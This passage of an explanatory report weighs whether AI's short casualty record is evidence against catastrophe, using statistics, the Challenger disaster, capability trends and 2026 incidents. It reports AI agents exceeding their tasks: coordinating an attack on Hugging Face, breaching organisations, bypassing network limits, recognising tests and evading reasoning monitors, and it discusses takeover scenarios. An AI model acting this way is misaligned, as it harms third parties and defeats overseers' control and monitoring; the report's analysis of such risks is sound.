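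Counting chatbot conversations instead of years doesn't lower the upper limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe, because it only divides the same four years into smaller pieces. Suppose people have had a trillion conversations in those four years, none of which has led to a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the risk per conversation is at most 3 in a trillion. At 250 billion conversations a year, a risk of 3 in a trillion adds up to a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe each year.

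The record is even less reassuring if AI use is growing. If use doubled every year, the first four years would total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of use, and the fifth year alone would add 16. The fifth year would then carry slightly more risk than the first four combined, even if the software never changed.

### How far to change one's mind

The rule of three shows which risks the record excludes, but not how much the record should change an existing opinion. Bayes' rule gives the size of that change by multiplying the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of how probable the evidence would be under each.

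Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of a disaster is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of four years without a disaster is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 if the risk is 10 per cent and 0.999⁴ = 0.996 if it is 0.1 per cent. After four such years, the odds move from 50:50 to 0.656:0.996, or about 40:60, and the person's overall estimate of the yearly risk falls from about 5 per cent to about 4 per cent.

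El Louadi is therefore right that the absence of a catastrophe should make people more sceptical, but the effect should be small. It would take about 28 years without a catastrophe for the same person to give the higher risk a probability of only 5 per cent. People who start with very different estimates would also continue to disagree. After four years without a catastrophe, someone who began 90 per cent sure of the higher risk would still be 86 per cent sure, while someone who began at 10 per cent would fall to 7 per cent.

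Even these small changes are justified only if the danger was present throughout the four years. Many people who fear a catastrophe think the danger begins only when AI passes some level of capability. If no system has reached that level, quiet years were equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 50:50. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that a system has already reached that level should move to about 45:55.

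If someone assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe only once it is slightly more capable than the newest system, and raises that threshold with each new release, they can learn nothing from a year without a catastrophe. Finding out whether growing capability is changing the danger requires studying the systems themselves, because counting years cannot show it.

### Disasters that would leave nobody to record them

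If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the deaths, so anyone who looks back will find a history without human extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. The "shadow" is the set of possible histories that nobody could have survived to observe.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a supervolcano with a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period, and a 10 per cent chance that humans survive if it does. Among 1,000 planets in this position, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets with people still alive, 1 in 11 would have had an eruption. People who took that frequency as the risk would estimate it at about 9 per cent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as eruptions become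 deadlier. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates from the historical record deserve no confidence at all.

The argument applies only to events that might leave no observers, so the shadow could distort estimates of existential risk but not of smaller catastrophes that most people would survive. If an epidemic that someone designed with AI had killed ten million people, billions would be alive to remember it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence. Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument mainly to natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, and note that the distant past is generally a poor guide to man-made dangers.

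Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow does not distort the evidence. Survivorship does mislead when a researcher picks the survivors afterwards. If he seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, he will find that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, but he would have found the same if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

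To test whether humanity's position is misleading in this way, Thomas imagines two people. Jack lives on Earth, which has a supervolcano. Jill lives on Mars, out of its reach, and has studied Earth's history. She would have been alive to learn of an extinction on Earth, so she can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth, and the only difference is that he could not have observed an extinction there. Thomas holds that people's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, not on evidence they might have had, so Jack should reach the same conclusion as Jill.

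On this view, the volcano example goes wrong because it neglects a base rate. It assumes that every planet is dangerous, but real observers don't know what kind of planet they live on. If there are also 1,000 safer planets, each with only a 10 per cent chance of an eruption per period, then after ten periods people will have survived on two or three of the dangerous planets and about 389 of the safer ones, so survival is strong evidence of living on a safer planet.

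Thomas accepts that survivors on any one kind of planet will have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But their survival also makes a low rate more likely, and the two effects cancel. Once Jack knows how many eruptions there have been, he can learn from people's survival how deadly eruptions are, but nothing more about how common they are. Over a long history, the observed frequency is therefore a good estimate of the true rate.

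Some philosophers would object that merely learning which observer you are can be evidence about how many observers exist, and so about how many disasters there have been. Thomas expects controversy here, but his case is stronger, because it is hard to see why two people with the same facts about a volcano should disagree about how often it erupts.

Which side is right makes little difference for AI. If Thomas is right, four quiet years move the odds on extinction in the earlier example from 50:50 to about 40:60, and if Ćirković and colleagues are right, the odds stay at 50:50. On Thomas's argument, humanity's survival for some 200,000 years, which the Effective Altruism Forum post used as its base rate, is good evidence that natural dangers rarely drive species like ours to extinction. But it isn't evidence about AI, which didn't exist for nearly all of that time.

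### When a few events cause most of the deaths

Disasters also vary in size, and in some fields a few very large events account for much or most of the total harm. This pattern is called a heavy-tailed distribution, and wars and epidemics follow it. Road deaths do not, because even the worst crash kills only a tiny fraction of the people who die on the roads each year.

The standard mathematical example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is more than x times the minimum size is 1/x^α. The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. If the smallest event kills one person and α is 1.1, the pattern is as follows:

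| Deaths in the event | How many events are larger | Share of expected deaths from larger events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 13 | 79% |
| 100 | 1 in 160 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 million | 25% |

Expected deaths are the long-run average number of deaths per event, including events too rare to have happened yet. About 40 per cent of expected deaths come from events that kill more than 10,000 people, although only 1 event in 25,000 is that large. A record of 1,000 events would have a 96 per cent chance of containing none of that size. The average in such a record would be six or seven deaths per event, whereas the true average is 11.

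Real disasters can be more extreme than this. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. A single epidemic at the 99th percentile, with 137.5 million deaths, would account for nearly 40 per cent of all the deaths on the list. Cirillo and Taleb therefore call it an error to compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. Unlike deaths from falls, deaths from epidemics in one year are a poor guide to the number in the next.

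They estimate an exponent of about 0.6 for epidemics (they report its inverse, 1.62). A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, which is impossible here because no disease can kill more people than there are. They therefore cap the toll at the world's population, which gives an average of about 7 million deaths. By this estimate, the average of the historical record is about 30 per cent too low.

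With only 72 events, the exponent is uncertain, and a value above 1 is quite possible. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) shows that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fits the same data about as well. The most extreme epidemics are less likely under the fitted log-normal distribution, but its average is still hundreds of times its median, so a short run of typical epidemics would be misleading under either distribution.

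Long gaps between large events can mislead people too. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found no trend in how often large wars had occurred over the last 500 years, contrary to the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that violence has declined. If the worst kind of war came at random once a century on average, a 70-year period would have a 50 per cent chance of containing none. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which includes this research, attributes misconceptions about the risk of war to such gaps. But with so few large wars, a real decline would also be hard to detect.

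Nobody knows whether deaths from AI follow a heavy-tailed distribution, because the record is too short and mixes car crashes with suicides and air strikes. One reason to expect a heavy tail is that companies install the same software in many places. A faulty update that reached every self-driving car in a country on the same morning could kill thousands, while an ordinary crash can kill only the people near the car.

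A heavy tail would make the low death toll so far weak evidence against a catastrophe, though it would not show that one is likely. It would also weaken Fortune's comparison of AI with COVID-19 and the atomic bombs, because Fortune compares ordinary years of AI with the worst events in other fields. Epidemics would also look fairly harmless if we judged them by a few typical years.

### Why missing mid-sized disasters matter

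People who find the record reassuring can reasonably reply that if small and large disasters have the same causes, there should be many that kill thousands for every one that kills a million, and the smaller ones should appear first. If no disasters that kill thousands have appeared, those that kill a million are probably very rare.

Suppose AI causes 100 fatal events a year and their death tolls follow a Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 1.1, an event that kills more than a million people would happen about once in 40,000 years. With an exponent of 0.6, roughly the figure for epidemics, it would happen about once in 40 years. A four-year record would probably not include such an event in either case.

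We can distinguish the two exponents much better over the same four years if we count mid-sized events as well as catastrophes. With the exponent of 0.6, we would expect about six events with more than 1,000 deaths each, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 500. With the exponent of 1.1, the expected number is only 0.2, so seeing none would be unsurprising.

Some mid-sized events may already have happened, however. The strike on the school in Minab killed more than 150 people, and AI was involved, although nobody has shown that it was a cause. If even a tenth of the 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war in Gaza would not have happened without AI, that campaign would count as an event with well over 1,000 deaths. It could also be counted as thousands of separate strikes. The’choice is partly arbitrary, and it affects how heavy the tail of the distribution looks.

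The reply is strongest when a large disaster is a small one repeated or enlarged. Hackers who use AI against power grids, for example, will differ in skill and luck, so there should be many local power cuts before a national one. Faulty medical software should harm patients in one hospital before it harms them in a thousand, unless all the hospitals install it at once.

A lack of mid-sized disasters does not show that a large one is unlikely if the large one could happen without smaller ones first. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there have been no mid-sized nuclear wars since then, but a first strike could escalate to a full exchange within hours. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would also cause no mid-sized disasters beforehand. The lack of such disasters is therefore evidence against accidents that gradually grow worse, but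 barely evidence against the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Defences can also prevent the smaller disasters that would otherwise warn of a large one. A dyke stops every small flood, so the land behind it stays dry until the sea comes over the top. There are no earlier floods to count, but measuring how close the water comes to the top may still give plenty of warning. Cirillo and Taleb mention that Dutch engineers used the highest sea levels, not the average ones, to decide how high the dykes should be.

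### Challenger's successful predecessors

NASA had measurements of this kind before it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

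Before Challenger was lost, shuttles had flown safely 24 times. By the earlier equation, that record ruled out only risks above about 12 per cent per flight. If the engineers were right, there was a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights, and if the managers were right, the chance was almost 100 per cent. Someone who had thought both figures equally likely should therefore have favoured the managers' figure by only about 56 to 44 after those flights. The loss of Challenger far outweighed that evidence. It multiplied the odds by 1,000 in the engineers' favour, because they had put the chance of a loss 1,000 times higher.

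The managers nevertheless treated earlier flights as proof of safety, even though hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets or leaked past them on some of those flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. He compared the managers' reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

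NASA had better evidence, from a safety officer who had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Of these, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Calculating a base rate like this requires a long list of similar cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has one for an AI catastrophe.

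The other evidence was the seals themselves. Feynman pointed out that if the true risk was not tiny, a reasonable number of flights should show troubles and near failures, and the flights had shown them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* quotes him as saying there had been "warning after warning after warning". This supports the argument from missing mid-sized disasters, provided that somebody also looks for near misses. If NASA had inspected the seals after every flight and found them undamaged, its managers would have had much better grounds for confidence.

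NASA could also exclude warnings by changing what it counted as a failure. Inspectors had found cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator treats a cracked blade as a failure, but some at NASA proposed counting only blades that had broken completely. Feynman observed that by this definition no engine had yet failed. Judging AI only by the number of deaths uses a similar definition.

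## Whether today's systems are a guide to later ones

The record of deaths linked to AI is a guide to the systems of 2027 only as far as they resemble the earlier ones. The space shuttles that flew safely before Challenger all had much the same design, so each flight was some evidence about the next. AI changes far more from year to year. Uber's self-driving test software failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path in 2018, while several of the lawsuits over chatbots concern GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

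### How quickly AI has changed

METR, a Californian research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. It uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has timed skilled people on most of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

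*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and says the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was nearly nine times o3's horizon little more than a year later, although METR had changed its set of tasks in between. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons have recently grown about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024, but forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

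METR says it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Hacking ability has grown too. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Roughly, the rating means a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. No earlier OpenAI model had received it, but the company's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, did as well. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a "High" rating for the ability to improve AI, according to the system card (the company's safety report) quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

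The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These percentages depend on both how often a model attempts such an attack and how often it succeeds, so some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than more frequent attempts.

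### Whether higher scores mean more danger

A model can improve much faster on tests than at real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where staff give AI messier tasks than METR does. The tasks that AI completed there were far shorter than METR's trend would suggest. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly than forecasts based on that trend predicted.

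METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and it compares the models with people who are new to a project, not with experienced staff. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with many steps without a human directing each one) also do much worse when METR assesses the quality of their work as a whole.

Scores also depend on test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but 62.7 per cent without OpenAI's supporting software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

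Naam's data are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do a year's research unaided. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because breaking into a computer resembles a METR task more than most office work does. The goal is clear, the attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked, and a hundred failures may have little consequence for the attacker.

El Louadi gives a more general reason to expect later systems to resemble today's. Performance has improved along a smooth curve as developers have increased computing power more than a millionfold. But the curve describes a model's average error, not what someone can do with the model. Steady progress can still make a dangerous task possible abruptly, just as a child who grows steadily reaches the door handle for the first time on a particular day.

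### The biology trial

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, a level meant for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Companies sometimes apply such ratings as a precaution, when they can't rule the danger out. That is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but the rating alone doesn't prove that a model would help a novice.

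The best direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

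The trial's main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no significant benefit. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The result is weaker than it looks because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. AI users were still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, in an analysis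 they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

So a very large benefit from those models is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. The trial also supports Naam's point, since the same models did very well on written biology tests. But it began in June 2025, when OpenAI's best models included o3, which had a 110-minute horizon. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. They also suggest that experts may gain more than novices, because experts can recognise a wrong answer, and a trial of novices doesn't measure that danger.

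### AI agents that broke into real computers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents. From July 11 to 13 the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

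Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on the attack in late August. A US senator opened an inquiry in September.

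On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The earliest test was in April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

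Nobody has reported a death from any of these incidents, so a count of deaths leaves them out.

### The incidents as early signs

People who fear a catastrophe have long relied on thought experiments and laboratory tests in which AI systems exceeded their instructions. Sceptics could reply that researchers had designed the tests to provoke this behaviour. In 2026 similar behaviour affected organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test.

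The Hugging Face attack also fits the theory fairly well. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. As in Minsky's example of the Riemann hypothesis, an ordinary goal led to harmful means without malice. If a more capable system had the same tendency and access to a power grid or hospital network, the harm could be much greater. El Louadi's 2025 claim that nobody had observed strategic awareness in AI now needs at least a narrower definition of the term, because hundreds of agents have coordinated an attack that nobody ordered.

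The UK institute's results support this reading, because GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, also supports it. That model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its written reasoning. Both changes make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

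However, these agents were taking part in a hacking test. It is less surprising for a system told to hack to attack the wrong target than for an office assistant to attack anyone. Trying to learn how a test works is also very different from trying to take over. The attack is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal by means their developers never approved, but METR's account doesn't suggest that these agents wanted power or tried to avoid being switched off.

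### The incidents as contained accidents

Those who see AI as a normal technology can point out that the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days and hurt no one, and that people could correct the faults in Anthropic's tests. On this view, if an agent is told to break into a practice target and its developer mistakenly connects it to a real one, the lesson is that developers should check what they connect agents to.

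The companies also changed what they did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Giving up a release is expensive, so it is better evidence of learning than a promise. Aviation became safer in much the same way, as investigators studied each accident and manufacturers corrected what had gone wrong.

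The 0 per cent comes from OpenAI's own test of a kind of failure it already knew about. In a different, independent test, the UK institute found that an early version of the same model often attacked targets it had no permission to attack. The results are compatible because the versions, tasks and safeguards differed, but together they suggest that OpenAI may have corrected one failure without correcting the general tendency behind it.

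The companies were also slow to notice. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, and Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins more than three months after the earliest test. The problems continued after the companies knew about them. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

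Faulty set-ups explain how some agents reached real computers, but not why hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together on an attack. The incidents therefore support the first reading more than the second on how AI agents behave. The second is right that people were able to stop the agents, but those were the agents of 2026, and later ones may be harder to stop.

### Whether smaller disasters would come first

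If smaller disasters came before a catastrophe, people would have a chance to prevent it. One reason to expect this order is that AI abilities usually improve in stages. Before any system could take over a country's infrastructure with near certainty, there would probably be systems that could try and fail. Such failures would be avoided only if every one of those systems held back until it was strong enough to succeed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't hold back, and their attack was soon discovered. Many developers are also building AI systems, some less carefully than others, so at least one system would probably fail early.

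A catastrophe may come without warning, partly because AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The failures we see may come from systems that are bad at hiding their behaviour, while those that are good at it cause no trouble until much later. If so, small incidents would show that some systems are dangerous, but the danger could remain after the incidents stopped.

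Smaller disasters might also come, but only shortly before a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of people AI could kill in one disaster grows tenfold each time the time horizon doubles. Going from thousands of deaths to millions would then take three doublings, or 21 months at the pace METR measured from 2019 to early 2025. If the time horizon grew tenfold each year, it would take about 11 months. The European Union's AI law came into force more than three years after it was first proposed. Even a clear warning might come too late for new legislation, though governments can act much faster in an emergency.

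### Whether anyone would act on a warning

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider whether accidents could persuade humanity to ban more powerful AI. They think that to have this effect, an accident would have to be large enough to frighten people, but large accidents are less likely than small ones. AI would also have to be clearly the cause, and the problem would have to be hard to fix, since otherwise the developer would fix it and carry on.

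By that standard, the deaths so far are poor warnings. OpenAI disputes the cause in the chatbot cases, and officials disagree about whether AI contributed to the deaths in Minab. The Hugging Face attack is clearer, but OpenAI responded to it with a new test and a new model.

A single frightening event often leads to more action than a steady toll. The Hindenburg disaster ended the age of passenger airships. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant injured nobody, but it contributed to a collapse in the building of new American plants, although orders had already been falling for some years. Cars kill more than a million people a year, yet *AI Survival Stories* notes that they continue to get larger. If AI kills people a few at a time, the total could become very large without changing people's minds about the technology.

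Even a frightening event might not slow down companies that are competing with each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a disaster would harm every competitor, whoever caused it. Because each would suffer the same loss whether it won or came second, the size of the loss doesn't affect the incentive to go first. A company that believes its own system is safer than its rival's may even speed up.

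A simplified example shows why. A company thinks that its own system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10 per cent chance. Being first is worth 100 units of profit. If a disaster would cost the company 1,000 units, going first is worth

100 + (0.10 − 0.05) × 1,000 = 150

compared with letting the rival go first. After a frightening accident, the company decides that a disaster would cost 10,000 units. Going first is now worth 600. The warning has made the company more afraid and more eager to win.

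This result depends on the company's belief that its rival will go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges that an accident would change the calculation if it led governments to hold developers liable or to stop both companies. A warning is therefore more likely to work if governments have agreed in advance how to respond.

### The "Climb to Armageddon"

If small disasters are useful warnings, preventing them might have a cost. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, turn this worry into an argument against safety measures, named after their subtitle, "a climb to Armageddon?" They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. Applied to AI,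 the argument is:

1. AI will eventually suffer a serious failure, for example one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So they shouldn't introduce these safety measures.

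They offer this as a puzzle, in which reasonable-looking premises lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous every year.

An optimist would reject the first premise because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, such as those who write the rules and the code. They add that near-perfect safety requires much more precision than causing damage does, and that even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a single bad period could be enough for a disaster. These are strong objections to the hope of perfect safety for ever, but they are weaker if AI stops becoming more powerful or governments limit its power, because safety measures then have a fixed standard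 to meet.

Another reply is that we can reduce the damage that failures cause, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If a power company can restore electricity by hand, a cyberattack will leave fewer of its customers without power, however capable the attacker is. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures like this, and they allow that handles fixed to the cliff in their analogy could both prevent falls and make them less severe. But they point out that any measure that makes AI seem safer may attract investment and speed up its development.

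The most damaging objection to the second premise comes from their own example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total death toll falls from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should save the village. Making the first disaster smaller helps only if it also makes the later ones smaller or less likely.

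Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI may be different, because an early disaster could lead people to prevent later ones. That is possible, but the argument depends on small disasters changing what people do. An AI company can continue after one, unlike a climber with a broken ankle. The incidents of 2026 only partly test whether people would change course, because they were far smaller than the failures in the first premise. OpenAI paused its training and abandoned one release, then released another model with the same Critical rating. If that is the usual response, allowing small disasters would add deaths without preventing a large one.

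A commenter on LessWrong's page about Cappelen and colleagues' paper objected that people such as Yudkowsky mainly want to pause or halt AI development. The paper's argument doesn't apply to a pause, because a pause would stop the climber from going higher, whereas chalk would help her do so.

*AI Survival Stories* draws a more modest conclusion. In one of its scenarios, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody is alarmed, and some years later a more powerful system destroys humanity. Safety researchers should still prevent such accidents, because preventing a particular one may barely affect the chance of a ban, while the people it would have killed are certain to benefit. But the scenario suggests that they should also work to make accidents and near-accidents lead to restrictions. A thorough public report on a narrowly averted disaster could give much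 of the same warning without the deaths, and METR's report on Hugging Face is a small example.

### What should change each side's mind

People who expect later systems to be manageable should become more worried if an agent in ordinary use acquires money or computing power, or resists being switched off, without being told to. They should also worry if independent testers find more unauthorised attacks in each new generation with all the usual safeguards on. If a larger biology trial with current models found that novices with AI succeeded several times as often as those without it, the 2025 result would no longer be reassuring. If the data from inside companies began to catch up with METR's trend, the main reason for discounting the tests would disappear.

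People who fear a catastrophe should become less worried if break-ins grow rarer while companies run more agents and the agents become more capable, provided that outsiders can inspect the logs. Otherwise, the agents may only have become better at avoiding detection. They should be reassured more if researchers who can examine a model's internal workings find that it behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. They should also be reassured if companies start to notice their own agents' break-ins within hours, before the victims do, and if competitors stop together in response to the next serious warning.

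## Whether attention to catastrophe takes away from present harms

The break-ins of 2026 gave people new reasons to worry about later AI systems. Critics such as Gebru and Bender would still make their distraction argument, that focusing on catastrophic risk draws attention and resources away from the people whom today's systems harm.

The claim that attention to catastrophe takes away from present harms is true only if those harms receive less attention than they would have if people had talked less about extinction. Heavy newspaper coverage of extinction doesn't establish this, and neither does the fact that women with low VioGén ratings get too little protection. If an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about football, the families suing OpenAI lose no coverage. Even when attention does shift, the shift is a mistake only if present harms deserved the attention more, which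 depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

Researchers can test three versions of the argument separately:

1. Public concern is limited, so people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. Money and researchers move from present harms to catastrophic risk.
3. Lawmakers who concentrate on catastrophe neglect present harms.

Critics also accuse AI companies of promoting talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation. This accusation is about motive, so it could be true or false whether or not the talk distracts people from present harms.

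### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Two sampled only Americans, 3,000 in one and 4,800 in the other, and the third sampled 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Each participant outside the control group saw five news headlines with a short opening text. Depending on the group, the headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

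Participants in the February study rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Those in the May study rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The June study, the largest, included all three ratings.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly. People still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

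One result does fit the distraction argument. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. The June study instead found a rise of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain. The June estimate and its reported significance level together make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

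So a few headlines have little effect on how seriously people take present harms. But the experiments were not well suited to detecting whether attention had shifted. Someone who rates two dangers can give both a 10, whereas a legislature or a newspaper often has to choose between them. The earlier studies also included rankings, which do force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Participants also answered straight after reading, not after years of following the news. And the control group had lived through the warnings of 2023 too. If those warnings had already drawn attention away from present harms, they would have affected every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

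Hoes told the University of Zurich that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, overstates her results by concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

### Money and researchers

Organisations that work on present harms did not lose their funding after the warnings of spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The League's 2021 grant from the foundation was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. The foundation's grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200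 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

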